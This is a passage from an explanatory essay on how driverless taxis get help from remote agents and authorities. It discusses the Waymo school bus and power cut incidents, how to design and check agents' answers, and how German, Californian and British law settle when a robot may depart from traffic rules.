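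Zoox monitors how busy its agents are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. This limits new demand, but it works only if the company acts before the cars are stuck. At the hearing, Waymo said that it had not immediately cancelled trips in progress because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

### Asking a better question

The prompt in Austin combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could therefore mean several things.

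| What the agent sees | Natural reply to the prompt | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| A yellow lorry | No | Go on if the road is clear |
| A school bus with its lights off and its stop arms folded | No | Go on with care |
| A school bus whose lights and arms are out of view | "No", if the agent takes it to mean "none that I can see" | Stay |
| A school bus with flashing lights or a stop arm out | Yes | Stay |

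The third row is the dangerous one, because an agent who cannot see any signals may give the same reply as one who can see that they are off. In its account, the board does not say whether the agent could answer "I can't tell". A better prompt would ask what the vehicle's lights and stop arms are doing, and offer "not visible" as a choice. The agent would then have to look for the stop arms before answering. The software already has the traffic rule and can apply it itself.

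Motional's practice of sending an agent a proposed plan carries a similar risk, because approving a plan is easier than finding its fault, especially if most of the plans are good. An agent who described the obstacle before seeing the plan would be less likely to approve a mistaken one.

Open questions take longer to answer. If they increased the average from 30 seconds to 45, the 70 agents would lose a third of their capacity. The extra time is acceptable for a car that has stopped for a school bus, since the bus will usually leave within a minute or so anyway, but it would have made the San Francisco backlog worse. At a dark signal, a narrow question is more useful, such as whether an officer is directing traffic, and the car need not ask if it can see that nobody is.

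### Checking the answer

A company could require a second agent to confirm any answer that lets a car proceed. Suppose agents wrongly say "No" for 20 of every 1,000 loading buses. If the second agent's mistakes were independent of the first's, only 0.4 wrong answers per 1,000 buses would get through. But both agents may see the same poor image and read the same confusing prompt. If half of the 20 mistakes have causes that would mislead anyone, about 10 remain after the second check. Showing the second agent a different camera view or wording the question differently would help make the mistakes more independent.

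A rule like this would have been harmful in the power cut, because almost every correct answer at a dark signal permits the car to proceed. If 90 per cent of requests needed a second agent, each request would take 1.9 answers on average, and the 70 agents could handle only 74 requests a minute instead of 140. Companies should keep the second check for the few answers that could lead to grave harm, such as one that releases a car from a stop it made for children.

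The software can also do some of the checking if it keeps its own estimate after asking. Suppose it estimates a 95 per cent chance that a bus's signals are active, and agents answer correctly 98 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such encounters, the signals are active in 950, and the agent wrongly says "No" in 19 of those. In the other 50, the agent correctly says "No" 49 times. So 19 of the 68 "No" answers are wrong, or 28 per cent. If the software had started at 60 per cent, only 12 of 404 "No" answers would be wrong, or 3 per cent.

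A "No" from a very reliable agent is therefore weak grounds for driving on when the car's own evidence was strong. With a 28 per cent chance that children are boarding, the car should stay where it is and ask again. This reasoning requires well-calibrated estimates. The car also has reason to treat the two answers differently, because it can accept "Yes, stay" with little risk even when its own evidence points the other way.

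In San Francisco, the cars often had no answer to check, so they needed a way to act without one. A car programmed with the rule for dark traffic signals could wait for an answer up to a time limit, then take its turn if it detects that the junction is clear and nobody is directing traffic. Cars should also require a stronger reason to ask as the queue of requests grows, since each needless question delays a car that has a better reason to ask.

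### One answer for many cars

Hundreds of cars in San Francisco were sending requests for help about the same power cut. One person could have confirmed the outage with the electricity company and passed this to every car in the area. Waymo's remedy is similar. After the power cut, it said it was updating its cars with information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the March hearing that it had trained more hotline staff and created a system for ranking problems by urgency.

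Sharing one answer saves the most work when the cars are unsure for the same reason, but a mistake in it reaches every car. A second agent can check the answer for the whole fleet in 30 seconds. Power returns to some streets before others, and an officer may take over a junction at any time, so the message should name an area and expire after a set period. Each car should still look for working lights and hand signals.

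Sharing the answer between cars would not have corrected the mistake in Austin, and could have led other cars to repeat it. The state of a school bus can change within seconds, so an answer that is right for one car may be wrong for the next. A mistaken "No" passed along a line of driverless cars would send all of them past the children. A warning is safer to share than a permission. The first car to detect a loading bus could signal others to avoid the street, and if it was wrong, they would lose only a little time.

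Some of these questions can be avoided. Koopman, a safety engineer, suggests in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could have used the school buses' online tracking to keep its cars away from them, or put safety drivers in the cars. The Austin school district had made a simpler request, that Waymo keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

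## Who may settle the question

The Austin school district knew better than anyone when its buses would be loading, but it could only ask Waymo to keep its cars off the road at those times. When a robot's rules do not settle a case, it may need help from someone who knows the facts or someone with authority over the road, and these may be different people.

Suppose a driverless taxi is waiting at a red light when a passer-by tells it that the light has been stuck for 20 minutes. If the local code treats a broken signal as a four-way stop, the taxi needs only that fact, so the passer-by needs no authority as long as the report is correct. If a police officer waves the taxi through instead, the officer's signal changes what the law requires of the taxi, whether or not the light is broken.

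A remote assistant usually supplies facts. The agent who answered "No" about the Austin school bus got the fact wrong. If the agent had replied "yes, but pass it anyway", the "yes" would have been correct, but the permission to pass would have had no legal force because a company's employee cannot waive a traffic law.

Some questions require interpretation rather than a fact or a permission, such as whether a one-minute wait behind a parcel van makes passing "necessary." Anyone can offer an opinion, and a company can adopt one for its own cars at its own risk, but only a court can give an answer that binds everybody.

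### Seven possible sources of an answer

Legal powers vary from country to country, so the table gives only the usual position.

| Source | What it can settle | What it cannot settle | How a robot could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | Who stops, goes or turns at this spot, even against a sign or signal | What the rule means in the next street or the next day | Uniform, patrol car, a call to the police control room |
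| Road worker | The way past the roadworks | Traffic rules beyond the roadworks | A registered worksite, with cones and signs that fit the order |
| Passenger | The destination, and whether to end the trip | Any departure from traffic law | The booking |
| Bystander | Nothing, though a warning may be true | Any departure from a rule | The robot's own sensors |
| Remote assistant | Facts visible on camera, and choices the company has delegated | Any departure from traffic law, unless a statute gives the assistant a say | A secure connection to the company |
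| Operating company | Its own instructions and operating limits | What the law permits | A secure message or software update |
| Regulator | The conditions of the company's permit, and official guidance | Most encounters while they are happening | The published order |

A case may need two of these sources. During the 2025 freeway fire, the police officer had authority over the road, but he phoned Waymo before driving its car.

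Passengers have the weakest claim to let a car break a traffic rule, since they gain most from a faster trip. The International Underwriting Association, an insurers' body, told a British consultation that a car should never exceed the speed limit at its user's request. Passengers have a stronger claim to make the car stop. Amendments to the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, the bill that became Germany's law on driverless vehicles, let the occupants, as well as the person who supervises the vehicle, deactivate it.

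### Checking a claim of authority

A robot can recognise a uniform, but anyone can buy a reflective jacket. Context is harder to fake. If a man is directing traffic beside a parked patrol car and other drivers are obeying him, he probably has the authority to do it.

How much proof of authority the robot needs depends on the order. Suppose a man in a reflective jacket signals it to stop, and the robot puts the chance that he has authority at 80 per cent. Obeying an impostor would lose 5 points through delay, and ignoring a genuine order would lose 200. The expected loss is 1 point for stopping and 160 for driving on, so the robot should stop at once. Then the man waves it into a closed street. Obeying an impostor could lose 500 points, and not following a genuine order would lose 20. The expected loss is 100 points for going in and 16 for waiting, so the robot should wait and check.

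If a robot stopped for anyone in a jacket and stayed stopped, a prankster could immobilise it, and a thief could trap its passenger. When it stops, the robot should therefore call a remote assistant, who can ring the police on a number the company already holds. This works when the police are not busy, but in a large emergency the control room may have nobody free to confirm an officer's gesture to a single car.

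Authorities can avoid the problem by sending orders electronically. A digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, shows that the police sent the message and that nobody has altered it. The message can also specify limits on the order, such as an area and an expiry time, which a hand signal cannot. But an officer who steps into the road may not have time to send a message, so robots will still have to read gestures.

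### Germany: the vehicle proposes and a person decides

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow vehicles without drivers in approved operating areas. The *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), from the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, lists "no driver" and "no remote driving" among the starting points of the amendment. The Act creates the role of technical supervisor, which the text published by the justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz) defines as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve driving manoeuvres for it.

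Suppose a driverless shuttle comes up behind a broken-down lorry on a street with a solid centre line, and the law allows no exception for passing it. The Act then prescribes this sequence:

1. The shuttle works out that it could continue only by breaking traffic law. As the Library of Congress (2021) explains in an English summary, it must then enter a minimal risk condition without waiting for anyone to tell it to. It stops in the safest place it can reach and turns on its hazard lights.
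2. It proposes possible manoeuvres to the technical supervisor, such as crossing the line to pass the lorry, and sends the data needed to judge them.
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal, and may release the manoeuvre only if it would not endanger road safety.
4. The shuttle checks the manoeuvre against its surroundings. If it would endanger people, the shuttle must refuse it and stay in, or return to, the minimal risk condition.
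5. Otherwise the shuttle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

Neither the shuttle nor the supervisor can get past the lorry alone. The software cannot decide that a rule is worth breaking, and a supervisor who overlooks a cyclist cannot force the shuttle into the cyclist's path. The shuttle is also already stopped when the sequence starts, so a slow reply delays it but does not leave it moving without instructions.

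The weak point of this procedure is its trigger, because the shuttle has to detect that continuing would break the law. That is easy with a solid line and no exception but hard with a word like "necessary". If the shuttle misses a case, it goes ahead without alerting the supervisor. It is also unclear whether a release makes the manoeuvre lawful, since a supervisor's power to let a vehicle proceed is not the same as the police power to suspend a rule on the spot.

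The requirement for a natural person is also in dispute. In its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the German industry association Bitkom proposes letting a company serve as technical supervisor, with clearly assigned roles inside it. Bitkom argues that this would make larger fleets practical, and it would suit an operation where dozens of people share the work in shifts. But a duty placed on a named person discourages careless approval. If a company held the role, the law would need another way to ensure that the record shows who released each manoeuvre.

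### California: officials reach the company directly

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the state's rules on 28 April 2026. Some took effect immediately and others in stages. Three of the new rules affect who can settle a case on the street.

Companies must give first responders a two-way communication link and answer within 30 seconds. During San Francisco's power cut, one call from the city's dispatchers to Waymo lasted 53 minutes. The new limit applies only to answering, so a person who picks up in time may still need several minutes to move a car.

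Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless vehicles by electronic message, a practice known as geofencing. This power began on 1 July 2026, and a company has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, according to the legislature's summary of the bill behind the rule (California Legislature, 2026). The deadline applies only to the company's instruction, so a car stuck in traffic may take much longer to get out.

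A geofencing message removes most doubt about authority, because an official sends it to the company through an agreed channel and the cars do not have to judge whether a stranger at the kerb has the right to direct them. But the message specifies only an area, not a way out of it. If the only clear exit is the wrong way down a one-way street, the order to leave conflicts with the traffic code, and somebody still has to decide which to follow. Geofencing also suits a fixed scene better than a moving one. The traffic break on Interstate 280 would have required a zone that moved with the patrol cars.

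The third change lets police issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when they see a driverless vehicle commit what they believe is a traffic offence. The notice must state at least the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the vehicle's number plate. Officers could issue these notices from 1 July 2026, and companies have 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog.

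A notice records one officer's view of the law, which the company may dispute. Notices are likely to be more useful as they accumulate. If 30 officers in different towns issue them for the same manoeuvre, the company's reading of the rule is probably wrong, or at least the police do not share it. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman points out that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that the consequences of the record are what matter. The new rules let the DMV impose such consequences by restricting a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions. Its freeway ban on Waymo in November 2026 was a restriction of that kind.

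### Britain: three questions about breaking rules

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that review the law in Great Britain, began with the more general question of when a driverless car should depart from the ordinary rules. Their November 2018 consultation included three test questions, and their *Automated Vehicles* (2019) analyses the 178 responses.

The commissions asked whether a driverless car should ever mount the pavement. Of the 124 respondents who addressed the question, 56 per cent expressly accepted doing so to let an emergency vehicle pass, 52 per cent to avoid a collision, and 37 per cent to keep traffic flowing. Supporters mostly argued that the car should have the same options as a human driver. Opponents pointed out that a pedestrian has no protection in a collision, and that blind or deaf people might not know that an ambulance was coming.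 The research centre Transport Systems Catapult added that a car's sensors may not detect someone stepping out of a garden gate.

These objections are much stronger against a swerve at speed than against a slow climb onto an empty kerb. Several respondents made this distinction. The road safety charity Brake said "never" to sudden manoeuvres but accepted slow movement onto the pavement for emergency vehicles if the developer had shown it was safe.

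The 123 people who responded on speed limits were split about evenly. Police guidance in Britain has generally allowed drivers a margin of 10 per cent plus 2 miles an hour before enforcement, so 35 is tolerated in a 30 zone. Some respondents wanted driverless cars to have the same margin, for example to finish overtaking or to avoid braking sharply at a lower limit. In a motoring organisation's poll of 2,201 drivers, 85 per cent supported exceeding the limit within the margin for safety, and 68 per cent to maintain traffic flow.

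The Crown Prosecution Service replied that the margin concerns enforcement and does not permit anyone to drive above the limit. This argument is stronger. The police leave a margin partly because their equipment has limited accuracy, and a company that programmed 35 into every car would turn a decision not to prosecute into a right to speed. Transport Systems Catapult warned that manufacturers would then compete to use the whole margin. Transport Canada made the best opposing argument, that a car travelling more slowly than everyone around it can increase the risk of a collision. That is a reason to reconsider a particular limit, or its enforcement, for all drivers.

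The last question was whether a car may "edge through" pedestrians, so that someone who does not move faces some chance of injury. Of 125 respondents, about 60 were strongly opposed and about 30 argued in favour, mostly with conditions. Charles Fox, who uses game theory to study such encounters, gave the strongest argument in favour. He argued that if people learn that a car will always give way, they will always step in front of it, and it will never get anywhere. He concluded that the car needs a small, credible chance of making contact.

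Fox's premise is plausible, but people also let cars through for other reasons, such as courtesy or wanting to clear a blocked street. Apollo Vehicle Safety, an engineering consultancy, distinguished between edging forward to encourage people to move and deliberately allowing contact. A car can edge forward and still stop for anyone who doesn't move. The Freight Transport Association would have allowed edging only among people who were already moving.

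Some respondents wanted to leave all such decisions to a person in the vehicle. The Metropolitan Police said that a car should always obey the law, and that the human in charge should decide on any deviation. A driverless taxi has no such person, so the decision falls to a remote assistant or to whoever wrote the software.

### The careful and competent driver

In the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Parliament required a statement of safety principles rather than answering the three questions one by one. The principles must be framed so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a variable standard, like Hart's example of due care. It is higher than the standard of the average driver, who is sometimes tired, distracted or drunk.

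The Department for Transport published a draft of the statement, containing ten principles, in *Automated vehicles* (June 2026). The first is that vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions such as roadworks. The eighth, on emergency services, includes detecting and safely responding to instructions from them and from "other authorised officials". The draft does not explain how a vehicle should tell who is authorised.

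The principles also do not mention pavements or rank themselves against one another. A careful and competent driver might creep onto an empty kerb to let an ambulance pass, which would satisfy the principle on emergency services and perhaps breach the one on traffic law. In the 2019 responses, the law firm Burges Salmon noted that road traffic legislation often excuses a driver who has "reasonable cause", but that applying those words involves very complicated decisions.

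Participants in government workshops on the "careful and competent" standard often found the phrase ambiguous. Driving examiners may end up deciding much of what it means. British driving test officials have adapted their assessment framework to driverless vehicles, and the Dutch vehicle authority defines the careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. An examiner can judge a whole drive without a complete list of rules, but only for the situations that come up in the test.

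The consultation on the draft ran until 9 September 2026, and the government plans to lay the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). The full framework is expected in late 2027, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

| | Germany | California | Great Britain |
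|---|---|---|---|
| Main moment of decision | During the encounter | During an emergency, and after an alleged offence | Before the vehicle is authorised |
| Who decides | The technical supervisor, subject to the vehicle's danger check | Emergency officials, the police and the DMV | The Secretary of State, guided by the safety principles |
| Main weakness | The vehicle must first notice that it would be breaking the law | An order may leave a car with no lawful way to obey | The principles do not settle particular conflicts |

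The approaches could be combined, because they work at different times. A car could pass an examination before it is authorised, obey an emergency message on the street, and otherwise stop and propose an action to a supervisor.

### From an answer to a rule

If a fleet of robots meets the parcel van every day, asking a person about it each time makes little sense. A company can turn past answers into a rule, provided it knows what kind of answer each one was.

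The robot's log should record the scene, the robot's question, the reply, who gave it and on what basis. German law requires part of this. Under section 1g of the Road Traffic Act, the vehicle's keeper must store the number and times of manoeuvres a supervisor has approved. Those records would show that supervisors often let vehicles pass vans, but not why.

Suppose a company reviews 400 questions about parcel vans. In 240 of them, the agent supplied a fact, such as that the van had broken down, and the existing rule then settled the question. These cases call for better detection, not a new rule. In another 10, a police officer waved the taxi past. These should not become a rule either, because each time the officer permitted only that crossing. In the remaining 150, the facts were clear and the agents had to decide whether passing was "necessary". They said yes in 90 and no in 60.

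A split of 90 to 60 shows mainly that the agents did not share an understanding of the word. It is not a good enough reason to make the majority's "yes" the rule, or to train the software on the agents' replies, which would have much the same effect. Reviewers need to look for what separates the approvals from the refusals. Perhaps the agents usually approved when the van's driver had gone into a building and usually refused when the driver was in sight. The company's lawyers could then ask whether that distinction has any basis in law, and draft a rule for the cases it covers.

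Before releasing the rule, engineers can run it on stored encounters to see which decisions it would change. They can then try it on a few cars, and give it a version number and a review date when they release it to the whole fleet. A rule drawn from 150 reviewed cases relies less on guesswork than the frozen definitions Hart described, although the cars will still encounter vans unlike any in those cases.

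A regulator can clarify the rule for every company at once. In 2019, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission proposed a forum in which developers and regulators would discuss how road rules apply to driverless vehicles. Among other tasks, the forum would give guidance on vague terms and on how two driverless cars should resolve conflicts that human drivers settle with a nod or a wave. The commissions pointed to Singapore, where a technical reference ranks safety above traffic flow and discusses crossing double white lines to pass an illegally parked car. They also warned that no digital highway code could give a precise rule for every case.

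*Automated Vehicles* (2022), by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, recommends that a regulator, instead of the criminal courts, deal with a driving offence caused by an automated system. The regulator and the responsible company would establish what happened and use the findings to improve safety.

### Traffic law made in private

There are good reasons to give the same answer every time. Other road users can learn what a driverless taxi will do, and the outcome does not depend on which of 70 agents takes the question. A mistaken rule is also easier to find and correct than many separate mistaken replies.

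The objection is that the company would be making traffic law. A human driver's decision that passing a van is necessary affects one street for a few seconds, and a police officer or a court may disagree with it. If a company makes that decision for 3,000 cars, residents live with a new rule that nobody voted on, debated or published. The company's interests also differ from the residents', because a taxi company earns more when its cars wait less. Fox told the British consultation about informal talks with a car maker that was interested in programming its cars to behave towards other road users in keeping with its brand image of assertiveness and masculinity.

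Companies cannot avoid choosing, because a car behind a van must either pass or wait. If the company writes no rule, agents or a trained network will make the choice, and their decisions are just as private and harder to inspect. This justifies having a rule, but not keeping it secret or giving the company the final decision.

A better answer is to limit what companies can decide for themselves. A company should be free to interpret a rule more strictly than the law may require, such as by always waiting behind a working delivery van, as long as the waiting does not unfairly burden others. If it adopts a more permissive reading of an ambiguous word, it should publish that reading and tell the regulator, who can overrule it. If it wants its cars to do something the law plainly forbids, such as driving at 35 in a 30 zone, it must get permission from a public body.

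Publishing specific rules is more useful than publishing general statements of values. In the 2019 responses, 71 of 115 respondents wanted developers to publish their ethics policies, but the motor manufacturers' trade association objected that such documents would be too abstract to be informative. A rule such as "Our cars may cross a solid line to pass a delivery van after two minutes" is concrete enough for a cyclist to object to. Anyone who follows the cars for long enough can work out most of their rules, so secrecy would do little to prevent the copying that companies may fear.

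Official review carries a risk too, because a regulator may come to serve the industry it oversees. One respondent, Jacob Hardy, called this regulatory capture. The forum that the commissions proposed would have an independent chair and report to the public and to a wide range of interest groups. This would help if pedestrians and disabled people had a real say in the forum.

The regulator may also be slow. The commissions asked about cars mounting the pavement in 2018, and the draft principles of 2026 still give no specific answer. Cars on the road need some setting in the meantime, and a company will have to choose it. If the company publishes its rule with an expiry date, it will at least have to defend its choice again when the rule expires if the regulator still has not decided.
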